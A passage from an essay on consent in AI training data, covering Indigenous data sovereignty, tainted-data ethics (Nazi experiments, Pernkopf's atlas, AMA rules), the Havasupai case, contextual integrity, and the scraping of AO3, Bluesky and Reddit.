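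Two technical arrangements could let a community give an AI model access to its material and withdraw that access later. One is retrieval from a server that the community runs. Suppose the Passamaquoddy wanted people to be able to ask a chatbot about trading songs. The tribe would keep the transcripts and translations on its own server, which would return only the passages that the tribe had opened to that kind of user, with their labels attached. The tribe could stop sharing a song at any time. The chatbot company would still receive each passage, so a contract would have to forbid it from keeping passages for training. Users could also copy what they read.

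The other is FlexOlmo, a language model design that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI published in 2025. It starts with an ordinary model trained on public text. Each owner of a private collection takes a copy, adds a new module, and trains it on the owner's own computers while the shared part stays fixed. The owner then sends back the module's weights and keeps the texts. The developer joins the modules into one network, where a component called a router sets how much each module contributes to the next word. An owner can later ask the developer to remove its module, and the rest of the model works without retraining.

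That largely removes the main weakness of consent to training, which is that nobody can take it back. But if the developer has published the full model, people who downloaded it still have the module, and a determined user might get a module to reproduce parts of its texts. The public part of the model may also have already been trained on Mooney's book. The researchers tested the design on collections that stood in for private data, not on a community's archive, and many communities' archives would be too small. Thirty-one cylinders hold at most an hour and a half of sound, which is far too little to train a useful module. Retrieval is the better choice for a small archive, while a module might suit a broadcaster with thousands of hours of recordings.

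### Three requests for Algonquian words

Events in Canada in 2023 show how community control works when outsiders ask for access. The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project hosts online dictionaries, verb guides and stories for a family of Indigenous languages spoken from the Atlantic to the Rockies. Linguists and Indigenous editors have built it over more than twenty years, and each language group has its own editors. People look up more than a million words a year.

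Linguists at a European university approached the project in July 2023. They were using AI to study how word forms change, mostly in Indo-European languages, and wanted Algonquian data to make their work less one-sided. They asked for the files or permission to scrape the site, and for permission to publish the database afterwards. After several messages and a meeting, they drew up an agreement that followed OCAP and tightly limited use. The Indigenous group declined, largely because of what another team had just done. The linguists accepted the decision and left the Algonquian languages out.

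The other team were computer scientists working on machine translation. Indigenous organisations and scholars had already told the professor in charge that they were not interested at the moment. In March 2023 the professor's students asked the project for one language's full database and were told they needed the language group's permission. They took the dictionary's trilingual example sentences anyway, which the site did not offer to the public in that form, and trained their system on them. In October 2023 they presented the work at a conference as a collaboration with the Indigenous group. One of the dictionary's Indigenous editors happened to be in the audience. The organisations and the editors wrote to demand that the team delete every copy of the data, including backups, and stop calling the work a collaboration.

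In 2023 a web design company offered to modernise an Indigenous institution's database of oral stories. The person who signed the contract judged the site by its appearance and did not know how the database worked. The company scraped the stories from the public pages, rebuilt the database with many errors, and put it on a commercial server whose terms nobody at the institution knew. It charged a large sum, probably about ten times the cost of a proper update.

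Asking first worked in the European case, but supporters of community control should admit that the refusal left a study with less evidence about languages that researchers already neglect. The computer scientists' case shows that a refusal is ineffective unless somebody notices a breach, and there somebody noticed only by happening to be in the audience at a conference. The web company could claim permission because it had a signed contract, but the person who signed it did not understand what the institution was agreeing to. Community control must also meet the standard of meaningful consent, which an official's signature does not guarantee.

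Afterwards the project put a notice on its sites prohibiting data mining and scraping. The first draft had prohibited them only "without permission", but the staff realised they had nobody to handle requests or consult all the groups concerned. They also stopped some work on open access and on tools for sharing data. The lack of staff had turned a right to grant or refuse access into a blanket refusal, which is another form of exclusion.

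The most serious practical difficulty for this view is that deciding takes time from fluent speakers and elders, who are few and already busy. Developers who want an answer could pay for it through a fund that the communities manage, with the same payment for a "no" as for a "yes". Otherwise a company can send out a few hundred letters, hear nothing and treat the silence as agreement, which free, prior and informed consent does not allow.

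### What Indigenous organisations are asking for

The Expert Mechanism's 2025 study gives such requests a basis in human rights. It advises governments and companies to recognise Indigenous peoples' sovereignty over data about them or collected from them, and to follow local rules, or CARE where there are none. It explicitly applies this advice to generative AI. It also calls on states to hold AI producers accountable for violating intellectual property rights, and encourages states to invest in AI projects led by Indigenous peoples.

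In July 2026 the Expert Mechanism held a panel on AI in Geneva. Maren Storslett of Norway's Sami Parliament said that consent should apply throughout the life of an AI system, and also welcomed AI as a way to keep small languages in use. Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawaii at McGill University, said that people working on "data sovereignty" agree on little about what it means or how to put it into practice, and that the existing standards in Canada and the United States are guidelines without the force of law. In *EMRIP19* (2026), its statement to the panel, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus objected to treating consent as "simply clicking a box". It wants decisions to follow each people's customary law, because the knowledge is collective.

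The most detailed demands come from people who work on language revival. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body that British Columbia set up in 1990, wrote *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, last revised in June 2026, with the Endangered Languages Project and the researcher Aidan Pine. They want community partners to have full ownership of the data and models and to decide who may use synthetic voices. They oppose releasing data or models openly without clear consent from a community language authority, partly because Meta released speech models for four Indigenous languages in Canada. They also advise communities to publish terms of use, protect their sites against scraping and consider closing some material to the public.

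In one of their ten questions for technology companies, they ask how a company uses material that may count as "public domain" while respecting Indigenous authority over it, and how it gets consent from communities as well as copyright holders. To answer, a developer with Mooney's book in its corpus would have to describe its process or say that it has none.

UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, is promoting data commons, which are shared arrangements through which communities set the terms for access to their linguistic and cultural data. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), UNESCO, Microsoft and the research group The GovLab brought Indigenous leaders and others together in New York in September 2026, and UNESCO published the conclusions in October. A six-month programme will train and mentor five or six Indigenous-led projects. None of this is binding, and AIthropology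 Lab notes that a technology company helped convene the people who are supposed to set its terms. Still, a commons could pool the work of answering requests, which the Algonquian project lacked the staff to handle.

### What the Eastern Band or a forum could decide

A developer who accepted this view would write to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians before using Mooney's formulas, offer to pay Cherokee readers for their time, and leave the text out until the Band replied. The Band might set different terms for different parts, such as agreeing to the use of the animal stories, refusing the love charms, and letting enrolled members who are studying with a healer retrieve some curing texts. It might allow the formulas to be used only to improve software that reads Sequoyah's script, under a contract that bars any other use. Or it might decide that after 135 years in print the book can do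 no more harm. Cherokees also have two federally recognised governments in Oklahoma, and if the three disagreed, an outsider would be in no position to choose between them.

The Band could not control the copies already online, because it cannot license a public-domain book or label Project Gutenberg's edition of it. A developer could choose to follow the Band's decision, but a competitor could still download the file. For now, community control works better as a rule that developers adopt or governments impose than as a power the Band can use alone.

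The epilepsy post fits less easily, because the woman who wrote it belongs to no nation with elders or a government. The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* describes CARE as relevant beyond Indigenous data, and a support forum is a community of a sort. Its members could elect a few people to answer requests from AI companies, and they might well agree to share posts about seizures and side effects for medical research. They could also train a FlexOlmo module on their posts and withdraw it if the developer broke its promises.

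But a vote by the forum could not supply her consent. She deleted the post, and other members have no more right to release it than the company has. Her sister, whose illness it also reveals, was never a member. People have to control their own personal information, and the forum can at most act as their agent by passing on deletions and refusing requests that ignore them. If the forum had trained a module on data that included her post, it could retrain that module without her words, using far less computing than retraining a whole model would take. It could do nothing about the copy that a crawler saved in 2021 unless the company that later downloaded it chose to ask the forum.

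## Does the wrong done in collecting pass to those who learn later?

A developer who downloads Mooney's book in 2026 never threatened Swimmer's pay, and a company that finds the epilepsy post in an old crawl did not copy it from the forum. Supporters of open training therefore think the blame lies elsewhere. Doctors have argued about this for decades, because medicine also has tainted data, meaning information obtained by wronging the people it concerns. Their main case is the research that Nazi doctors did on prisoners. That research was incomparably worse than anything Mooney did, so a rule against using it would not automatically cover his book. But if scientists do no wrong by using the Nazi results, Mooney's methods can hardly make it wrong for a developer to use his book.

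### The freezing experiments at Dachau

Scientists at the Dachau concentration camp wanted to know how cold kills people and how to revive people who are freezing to death. They held prisoners for hours in tanks of icy water or left them naked in freezing weather, then tried to warm some who were close to death. *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* (Caplan, 2021) reports that the scientists used 300 to 400 prisoners, mostly Poles and Russians, and killed about 80.

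Armed forces in many countries, including the United States, used the results after the war. In 1988 Robert Pozos, who studied hypothermia at the University of Minnesota, asked Caplan, who taught medical ethics there, whether he could use them too. Pozos's own volunteers had consented, and he had never cooled them close to death. He was horrified by the Dachau report but thought it could save lives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can Evil Beget Good?*. John Hayward, a Canadian hypothermia expert, used the data because "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world", as quoted by the television series NOVA.

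Pozos and Caplan held a conference on the question in 1989, which some camp survivors attended. In *Indignity of Nazi data*, Farahani and Janhonen (2024) report that by 1992 Pozos had changed his mind and thought researchers should not cite the results, though he still wanted scientists to have access to them.

### Why some researchers refuse such data

In 1991 the ethicist Stephen Post argued that because the experiments were so appalling, using their results is also wrong, at least on the face of it. Schweikart and Chaet (2021) quote him in *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions*, an article on the American Medical Association's ethics code. Stated this briefly, the argument assumes that the wrong passes from the experimenter to the reader. Other writers have tried to explain how.

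One explanation is that anyone who uses the data wrongs the victims again. The Nazis treated prisoners as material, and a scientist who uses the results without asking anyone does the same. Farahani and Janhonen connect this with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. They also describe the view of the philosopher C. V. A. Quinn, who ties dignity to control over one's own life and concludes that victims, or their families, must control the data. Quinn's view is very close to community-controlled access. It assumes that the dead have a dignity that later people can damage or restore, which is disputed.

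Another explanation is that if journals publish cruel research, ambitious scientists may learn that their profession forgives cruelty that produces useful results. Czech, Weindling and Druml (2021) argue in *From scientific exploitation to individual memorialization* that ethics codes focus too narrowly on the individual victim's rights, and that unquestioned use of such results also corrupts medicine and society.

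The neuropathologist Julius Hallervorden accepted the brains of hundreds of patients whom the Nazis had murdered in their "euthanasia" programme. He told a US investigator, "It really wasn't my concern where they came from". Prosecutors never charged him, and German and Austrian researchers went on using brains taken from victims for decades. In 1952 Heinrich Gross, who had been involved in killing children at a Vienna clinic, published the first of a long series of papers based on their brains.

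Hallervorden's excuse sounds like a developer's claim that it only downloads what others have posted. But he was taking brains while the murders continued, and Czech and colleagues note that he had approached the killers himself. Reading his papers now cannot cause another death. A company that buys freshly scraped forum posts is more like Hallervorden than like his present-day readers, because its money can pay for the next scrape.

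Catholic moral theology offers a way to grade these cases by how closely a person cooperates with a wrong. Farahani and Janhonen cite the Vatican's 2020 guidance on Covid vaccines, which disapproves of the abortions behind certain cell lines but accepts taking vaccines developed with those lines, because the people who take them are remote enough from the abortions. Farahani and Janhonen think that a researcher who deliberately selects Nazi data is much less remote. On this scale, a student who asks a chatbot about Cherokee medicine hardly cooperates with Mooney, while a developer who knows the story and adds his book cooperates to some degree. Most developers fall in between, because they didn't choose the book specifically but did choose to collect the web without checking what was in it.

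### Why others would use it

Some scientists answer that a temperature reading is neither good nor evil. Farahani and Janhonen correctly reply that the objection concerns what people do with the reading, but that doesn't show that using it is wrong. *The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* argues that a causal link to a past wrong is not enough to make present research unethical, and that researchers ought to use what they have when the benefit is great enough.

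The best argument for using the Dachau hypothermia results is that they might save a life. If they showed how to revive a sailor pulled from the sea, a doctor who ignored them out of respect for the prisoners would let him die without helping the prisoners. Caplan accepts use when there is no other way to save a life or prevent disability or intense suffering, but he rejects national security as a reason. The argument fails if the results are unreliable, and scientists disagree about whether they are. The prisoners were starving and sick, so their bodies may not have reacted to cold as a healthy sailor's would.

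A more emotional argument is that ignoring the results wastes what the victims suffered. Farahani and Janhonen object that this measures the prisoners' lives by their usefulness as research subjects, as the Nazis did. In 1998 the ethics council of the American Medical Association (AMA) noted that people also argue the reverse, that anyone who uses the results extends the evil into the present. Both arguments assume that later events can change the moral character of what happened in 1942. It is hard to see how they could, and the council's observation weakens both arguments equally.

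Refusing to use something can also hide it. Around 1990, German universities and institutes discovered, or admitted, that they still held tissue from Nazi victims. The University of Tübingen traced where each specimen came from and published what it learned. The Max Planck Society, successor to the institute that employed Hallervorden, buried all its doubtful specimens in a Munich cemetery without documenting them thoroughly, so many of the victims were left unidentified. A developer that filters out coerced records without saying so makes a similar mistake. Publishing a list of what it removed, and why, would take very little effort.

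An article in The Conversation argues that using the data may be acceptable if society has broadly met its obligations to the victims, which are to recognise the wrong, punish the perpetrators and pay compensation. Colonial collecting was far less cruel than the Nazi doctors' experiments, but it does badly by this standard. Judges at Nuremberg tried Nazi doctors, but nobody ever called Mooney to account. The Smithsonian met one of the obligations a century late, when it acknowledged that researchers had gathered some of its collections abusively.

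### The American Medical Association's test

Moe, a journalist whose 1984 article was among the first to discuss the question at length, said that scientists should use the Nazi findings only if the findings were clearly valid and no other source existed. The AMA later adopted a stricter rule. In 1997 its policymaking body, the House of Delegates, asked for a ban on any material, including atlases, produced by methods that violated the Nuremberg Code, the principles on human experiments that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors. The ethics council stopped short of a ban. The AMA's *Release of Data from Unethical Experiments* (2022) prints the current rule, Opinion 7.2.2 of its code of ethics, with the council's 1998 reasoning.

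The AMA starts from the position that doctors should virtually never publish data from cruel and inhumane experiments. If ethical research can supply the same knowledge, they must use that research. Otherwise publication or use may be permissible if all of these conditions hold:

- Rigorous scientific analysis has validated the data.
- No other data of the kind exist.
- People would certainly die without the knowledge.

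Authors, reviewers and editors who meet the conditions should still disclose that the studies fell short of today's ethical standards, describe what was unethical about them, give a compelling reason for using the data, and pay respect to the victims. The 1998 report adds that a disclaimer does not make the original conduct any better.

The council did not think all tainted data equally bad, and asked for careful review rather than a near-ban where the conduct falls into a grey zone. It also let authors cite some long-accepted work without a disclaimer, and noted that the great anatomy book Vesalius published in 1543 came from dissecting executed criminals. *When Research Serves Good Purposes* likewise argues that permission should depend mainly on how the researchers got the data and how much good it could do. By these standards, Mooney's mix of payment and pressure falls into the grey zone.

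The test also doesn't fit records that matter as evidence of a crime. Hayward wanted the results of the Dachau experiments, but a historian reads a camp's register to learn what the camp did. Nobody thinks the historian must prove that lives depend on reading it. A model can learn from the register either as data or as evidence of the crime, so the reason for including it matters.

### Pernkopf's atlas

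The AMA's council gave one example of tainted work that doctors could easily replace, an anatomical atlas by Eduard Pernkopf. Some surgeons disagree.

Pernkopf, an anatomist in Vienna and a committed Nazi, published the first volume of his anatomy atlas in 1937, and the last appeared in 1960, after his death. In 1938 he became dean of the medical faculty and oversaw the dismissal of 157 of its 197 members. Several of his illustrators put swastikas or SS lightning bolts into their signatures, and the publisher later airbrushed out the swastikas. Surgeons admired the paintings, but few knew this history until the 1980s.

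Two doctors, Howard Israel and William Seidelman, pressed for an inquiry, and Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, formally requested one. The University of Vienna reported in 1998 that its anatomy institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed people. *Ethical considerations in the use of Pernkopf's Atlas of Anatomy* (Yee, Zubovic et al., 2018) states that more than half of the executions in Vienna were for political reasons.

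The atlas contains 791 illustrations, and artists made about half of them before 1938 or after 1945. According to Yee and colleagues, 41 certainly show executed people, and the origin of about 350 others from the Nazi years is unclear. Czech and colleagues write more cautiously that the inquiry made the use of Nazi victims highly likely but did not prove it beyond doubt. The true number could also include post-war paintings, since the institute kept victims' bodies for several years after the war and the inquiry did not count paintings from that period as suspect.

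The publisher stopped printing the atlas in 1994, but used copies still circulate. In 1997 the university wrote to libraries that held it, explaining its possible connection with Nazi victims and leaving each library to decide how to use it. *Body of evidence* describes how one medical library moved its copies from the open shelves to its history collection.

Yee and colleagues describe an operation in which the question became urgent. A 50-year-old woman had such severe nerve pain after several knee operations that she was willing to have her leg amputated. Her surgeon, Susan Mackinnon, had thirty years of experience but could not find the saphenous nerve in the patient's thigh. Mackinnon paused the operation, and Yee emailed her plates from the atlas. Mackinnon used them to finish the operation, and the patient recovered without pain.

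By the AMA's test, Mackinnon should not have used the plates, since the patient was in no danger of dying. Caplan's rule allows their use because the rule covers intense suffering. Rabbi Joseph Polak, who wrote guidance called the Vienna Protocol, holds that Jewish law permits and probably requires use of the atlas when it would certainly save a life. He asks users to know its history and treat the plates with respect. He has also warned against stretching the principle of saving a life, and an operation for pain does stretch it.

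The Medical University of Vienna, which has owned the surviving original paintings since 2019, thinks surgeons can manage without them. Its anatomists teach on about a thousand donated bodies a year, and they point out that one much-praised plate shows a very rare arrangement of a nerve as though it were normal. But students who never opened Pernkopf's atlas have still learned from his work, because one of his artists copied a number of the paintings for another leading atlas. Caplan describes this as tainted information "silently becoming a part" of medical knowledge. Language models learn from later retellings of Mooney in much the same way.

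### What 182 surgeons said

In 2017 some of the same researchers emailed a questionnaire to nerve surgeons, and 182 answered. Of these, 59 percent had heard of the atlas and 13 percent were using it. The researchers explained its history, asked respondents how they felt about using it, and then proposed four conditions for its use: readers first see an account of the atlas's origin, ethicists agree that using it would benefit patients, a rabbinical court rules that saving life justifies using it, and the victims receive an official memorial.

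| Response | All 182 surgeons | The 20 of Jewish descent |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable using the atlas, knowing its history | 69% | 40% |
| Undecided | 17% | 15% |
| Uncomfortable | 15% | 45% |
| Would refuse under any condition | 6% | 25% |

If the conditions were met, 93 percent of the undecided surgeons and 59 percent of the uncomfortable ones would use the atlas. Disclosure was the most popular single condition, at 38 percent. Another 29 percent would use the atlas regardless of the conditions. Among the surgeons of Jewish descent, the number willing to use it rose from 8 to 15, and the other 5 refused either way.

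These figures show that many people object less to using tainted work than to using it as though nothing had happened, but they show little else. Only a quarter of the surgeons who received the questionnaire answered it, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. About two thirds of the answers came through a teaching platform that two of the researchers had founded, and the researchers also asked whether it could show the plates alongside its videos. Twenty people are too few for firm percentages. The conditions were also hypothetical, and no authority can declare a consensus of ethicists.

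The researchers singled out surgeons of Jewish descent because Jews were the main target of Nazi murder. But the records identify only eight of the 1,377 executed people as Jewish, and most of the others were victims of the Nazi courts, including many members of the Austrian resistance. So the group they consulted most carefully was probably not the group in the pictures. A developer who consulted "Indigenous people" in general about Mooney's formulas would repeat this mistake.

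### Guilt and debt

Philosophers who write about benefiting from injustice distinguish sharing guilt for a wrong from owing something because one gained from it. People may owe something without sharing the guilt, though the debate over Nazi data tends to treat the two as one. Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* sets out the main theories, beginning with an example from the philosopher Daniel Butt.

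Four people farm an island, and each needs 200 kilos of a root to survive. One secretly diverts an underground river to steal her neighbours' water, but she makes a mistake and the water floods another farmer's land, raising that farmer's harvest to 400 kilos. The third farmer gets nothing and will starve, and the thief dies. The fourth has 700 kilos because she works harder than the others. Butt argues that the farmer with 400 kilos should feed the starving one because she gained from the wrong, although she is innocent and the fourth farmer has more to spare. This is called the beneficiary pays principle.

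A developer in the lucky farmer's position would not have to feel guilty about what Mooney did, but would owe the Cherokees something, though it is hard to say how much. If the value of a model came equally from every token, a developer who earned ten billion dollars would owe about seventy dollars for Mooney's book.

Other philosophers think the debt depends on more than the gain. Tom Parr thinks a benefit is tainted when the wrongdoer intended the recipient to have it. Mooney wanted the world to know what the Cherokees had known, so on Parr's view almost any reader's benefit would be tainted. Avia Pasternak thinks that people who could have refused a benefit but chose to accept it may owe more than they gained, which would matter for a developer who knows where a text came from.

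Unterreiner finds Pasternak's rule too broad, because it would penalise an anti-smoking campaigner whose budget grows when smokers die. Unterreiner argues instead that the wrong lies in voluntarily taking the benefit and using it mainly to enrich oneself. A linguist who used coerced recordings to build free software for the singers' descendants would do no wrong by this principle. A company that collects text from the whole web is not looking for coerced texts, so the principle hardly applies to it at first. It applies much more strongly if someone tells the company how Mooney got the formulas and the company keeps them because they help sell its product.

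### One document among trillions

Mooney's formulas easily meet the AMA's first condition. Healers wrote the texts for their own use, so they are probably more reliable than what frightened people tell an official. Whether the formulas meet the second condition depends on what the developer wants them for. Many other books could teach a model to write good English, but there may be no substitute if the developer wants a model that can answer questions about nineteenth-century Cherokee formulas. The third condition fails in both cases, because nobody will die without such a model.

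The case for learning from the epilepsy post is even weaker, because patients willing to share their experiences could supply the same knowledge about seizures, and doctors have better evidence about stopping medication in pregnancy.

A stronger example would be a colonial hospital's notes on a poison that nobody has studied since. But a doctor who needed those notes could get them by retrieval, with the history attached and the patients acknowledged. Training a model on them would still be unnecessary, and it would make the AMA's duties harder to carry out, because the model may use what it learned without disclosing the source.

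A single document in a training corpus therefore almost never passes. By the same arithmetic, each document adds almost nothing to the model, and people draw opposite conclusions from this.

The AMA puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to use the data. Supporters of exclusion argue that developers can't meet that burden for a document they don't need.

Supporters of open training reply that the AMA wrote its rule for papers like Hayward's, whose conclusions rest on the prisoners' deaths. A chatbot's explanation of a tax form, they say, does not detectably depend on Swimmer. They also argue that any profit the company makes from the wrong is too small to matter, and that including the wrongdoer's book among billions of other pages does not honour him.

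The reply is a good answer to the charge of profiting, but not to a complaint about secrecy. If the model recites a bear song or repeats what the woman with epilepsy hid from her employer, the developer has disclosed a secret, however little the text contributed to the model. The disclosure is the developer's own act, so the complaint doesn't depend on Mooney's guilt passing to the developer. The reply works best for material like the asylum's case notes, where the main complaint is about what the staff did at the time and the patients may well have wanted people to know about it.

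Both sides can also cheat by switching between counting records one at a time and counting them together. A developer can't call each coerced record worthless when asked to pay for it, then call the whole group indispensable when asked to remove it. Supporters of exclusion can't show that dropping one book loses nothing and conclude that dropping every such book would lose nothing too. If coerced records made up a thousandth of the corpus, the developer who owed seventy dollars for Mooney would owe ten million for the whole group.

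### What would settle it

Part of the dispute is factual, and researchers could test it by training two otherwise identical models, one with all the identifiable coerced material and one without it. The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that general ability would survive, but the concern here is what a model knows about the people in the records. If the models turned out alike, developers could not claim to need the material and would owe little for their gain. If the filtered model knew much less about colonised peoples, developers would have a real reason to keep the records and would owe more for using them.

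Evidence that demand from AI companies leads to more collecting without consent would also matter, because the argument that learning from the data encourages repetition depends on that link. Payments to scrapers would be a good place to look for it.

The AMA council's own distinction suggests that its presumption against use should not extend, at least in full strength, from torture to the sort of pressure that Mooney applied. For these milder cases, disclosure, payment and an honest attempt to ask the people concerned seem more fitting than a requirement that lives be at stake. If the Cherokees agreed to the use of the formulas on terms they had set, the developer would have little left to answer for in how Mooney collected them.

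## Is training a new use that needs its own consent?

The woman with epilepsy consented to other patients reading about her seizure when she posted about it. If training is a different use from the one she had in mind, a developer may need her permission to train on the post, even if the developer did nothing wrong in how the crawler got it.

Supporters of open training say that training on a public page is the same use as reading it. Anyone may read the page and learn from it, and a developer merely has software do this for billions of pages. Opponents say that training is a separate act, in which a company copies text in bulk to build a product, and that agreeing to be read does not cover it. Few people on either side think consent to one use covers every use, so the difficulty is deciding how different a use has to be before it needs its own consent.

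### The Havasupai blood samples

In a well-known medical ethics case, consent given for one purpose did not cover later uses. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon and have very high rates of diabetes, gave blood to Arizona State University researchers. The donors understood that the researchers were looking for a genetic cause of the disease. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia, which contradicts the Havasupai account that their people began in the canyon. The tribe found out in 2003, when a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a doctoral student's presentation and asked whether he had permission to use the blood. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining samples.

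Because the case settled, no court decided whether the researchers had needed fresh consent, so it is a moral precedent rather than a legal one. It is still useful because the consent form's wording favoured the university. The form described research into the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders", which include schizophrenia. The donors objected to the gap between the form and what they had understood when they gave blood. The gap between a website's terms of service and what most of its users understand is at least as wide.

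The blood for the later studies was already in the freezer, just as the epilepsy post was already in the crawl. The Havasupai still thought the researchers had wronged them, which counts against the idea that reuse is harmless whenever it takes nothing more from anyone.

But the later studies were about the Havasupai, and they produced claims about the descent and mental health of an identifiable tribe. A developer who trains a chatbot on forum posts usually wants it to learn fluent English and general knowledge, and has no interest in the people who wrote the posts. So the precedent fits some kinds of training better than others. A company that used epilepsy forums to build software for insurers that detects undisclosed seizures from the way people write would be doing much the same thing the Havasupai complained of.

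### Five things that can change

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a more exact way to tell a new use from an old one. In her 2009 book *Privacy in Context*, she argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in the way people in a given setting expect, not on whether it is secret or public. She calls this standard contextual integrity. For example, a patient expects her doctor to discuss her seizures with a specialist, but the doctor would break the rules of that setting by telling her employer about them.

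Nissenbaum describes any movement of information by five parameters: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it is shared, which she calls the transmission principle. Doctors receive information in confidence, for example, while friends tend to exchange it. Changing any of the five can violate the norms of the setting.

| Parameter | The post on the forum, 2021 | The post in a training corpus, 2026 |
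|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman and her sister | The same |
| Sender | The woman | A web archive |
| Recipient | Other patients, and worried strangers who searched for help | An AI company, and perhaps the users of its model |
| Type of information | Illness, medication, pregnancy, a secret kept from an employer | The same |
| Transmission principle | Offered to help others, who answer with their own stories; she can delete it | Copied in bulk, with no reply and no way to take it back |

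On this account, training is clearly a new use of the post. Supporters of open training have a good reply: search engines also copied the page in bulk, and nobody minded. But a search engine sends people to the forum, where they meet its members and its rules, and when a page disappears, its search result eventually does too. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* similarly says that website owners let crawlers in because they wanted people to find their sites, and calls the later use of those crawlers for AI a "bait and switch".

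Nissenbaum accepts that breaking a norm can be justified, because norms can be bad or out of date. She therefore also asks whether the new flow of information serves people, and the purposes of the setting, better than the old one did. A defender of training can reasonably argue that the forum exists to help people with seizures, and that a chatbot giving sound advice at three in the morning helps them too. But the chatbot doesn't need this woman's age, town and job to do that. Contextual integrity therefore gives stronger grounds for objecting to unfiltered scraping than to the model.

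The theory can also be hard to apply. *When research is the context*, by Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak, asks whether a whole platform is one setting or contains many, and suggests that a Reddit group for a rare disease might best be treated as a place for seeking medical information. On that reading, the epilepsy forum has the norms of a medical setting, whereas treating it as part of "the internet" would permit almost any use of its posts.

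It gives a weaker answer about Mooney's formulas. Swimmer's conditions were clear transmission principles, since he named who could listen and whom they could tell. The government broke those conditions when it printed the formulas in 1891, and anyone has been a possible recipient since. Training may make the formulas easier to find, because a person can now ask a model about bear songs without knowing that the book exists, but that is a small change compared with publication.

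### Fan fiction, Bluesky and Reddit

In the last few years, several online communities have learned that their members' writing was in a dataset. Their reactions are some of the best evidence of what the members thought they had agreed to.

Archive of Our Own, or AO3, is a free, nonprofit site where fans post stories about characters from existing books, films and games. In 2025 a user of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, posted the text of about 12.6 million AO3 stories. According to nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, the collection covers publicly accessible works numbered from 1 to 63,200,000, each with its author's username. It leaves out stories that authors had restricted to people with AO3 accounts.

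According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an entry in a fan-written wiki, the news broke on 15 April. By 23 April, this dataset and others the same user had made from six more sites had been deleted or disabled because of notices under US copyright law. The user then uploaded the files to ModelScope, a Chinese platform, which removed them within hours, and to a personal website based in Russia, where they stayed. The user also filed a formal objection to the notices.

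One defender of the dataset on Hugging Face argued that the nonprofit behind AO3 did not own the stories, so it had no standing to send the notices, and that the dataset was fair use anyway. Another said that the protest hurt only small developers, while large companies did the same thing without telling anyone. The second complaint is partly right, because the writers could object to this dataset on its public page, which had a description and a comment section, but they have no such page when a company scrapes the site for its own use.

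Fan writers also borrow other people's characters without asking. In an earlier dispute, in 2023, an AI writing tool turned out to be able to use the vocabulary of a subgenre of erotic fan fiction that hardly exists outside fan sites. Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* describes a commenter who told the fans that they and AI both create new work from existing material without permission, and that stricter copyright might endanger fan fiction itself. The writers can answer that they give their stories away to people who know the source and will write back. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan argue in *Beyond Style* that fan fiction loses its meaning outside the community that produces it. Contextual integrity explains the writers' anger better than copyright does, because AI training changed who received the stories and on what terms.

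After the scrape many authors locked their stories. Readers without accounts lost them, though the readers had done nothing.

In November 2024 Daniel van Strien, who works at Hugging Face, assembled a million posts from the social network Bluesky for training and testing language models. The dataset's description ruled out extracting personal information or impersonating users. Bluesky's users still protested. Many of them had left X, formerly Twitter, because it trained AI on their posts. Van Strien took the dataset down and apologised, writing that he had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". Bluesky answered that it was an open network which outsiders could crawl like any website, and that it was looking for a way for users to signal consent, though outsiders would decide whether to obey the signal.

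Reddit, by contrast, had made deals by mid-2024 that let Google and OpenAI use its content, while telling other companies that they could not take posts in bulk for commercial use without its approval. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reports that the deals helped Reddit raise the money it needed for its stock market launch that March, when investors valued it at close to $9 billion. Reddit's position depends on training being a separate use that needs permission, and on Reddit being the one to give it. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, went further and suspended users who tried to delete their old answers in protest at its deal with OpenAI, saying that they had licensed their contributions to the site "perpetually and irrevocably". If the epilepsy forum had such terms, its operator could sell her post even while she was asking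 for its removal.

### What users told researchers

Surveys matter because protesters are not a fair sample of users. In September 2020, Gilbert and her co-authors surveyed 1,212 American adults: 407 who used dating apps, 402 who used Instagram and 403 who used Reddit. Each person read 35 short scenarios in which someone collected data from the platform, and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the use was concerning and that it was appropriate. The researchers randomly varied who collected the data (an academic, a tech company, the police), what was collected, why, and whether users were told or asked for consent. This let them work out how much each detail affected the ratings.

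Consent had the greatest effect on all three platforms. People consistently wanted to be asked, while their views on the other details varied by platform.

According to Gilbert and colleagues, a 2018 study by Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes also found that most Twitter users did not know researchers could use their public tweets. About two thirds thought researchers should ask first. A 2020 study of Canadian users found that they were less comfortable with marketers and political parties looking at their data than with academics and employers.

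These surveys all predate ChatGPT and concern researchers more than AI developers, so they are poor evidence of what people think now. They are fairly good evidence of what people expected around 2021, when the woman in the example posted. As with other privacy surveys, the answers are also a weak guide to behaviour, because moving a slider towards "ask me first" takes no effort, while many people click past consent notices to save time. So the surveys show that users regard consent as the norm, but not how many would refuse if a company asked.

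### Data protection law in Europe and Brazil

Privacy regulators have had to decide this question in practice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable living people, even when it is public. It would cover the woman's post despite her nickname, because her age, town and job were enough for a colleague to recognise her.

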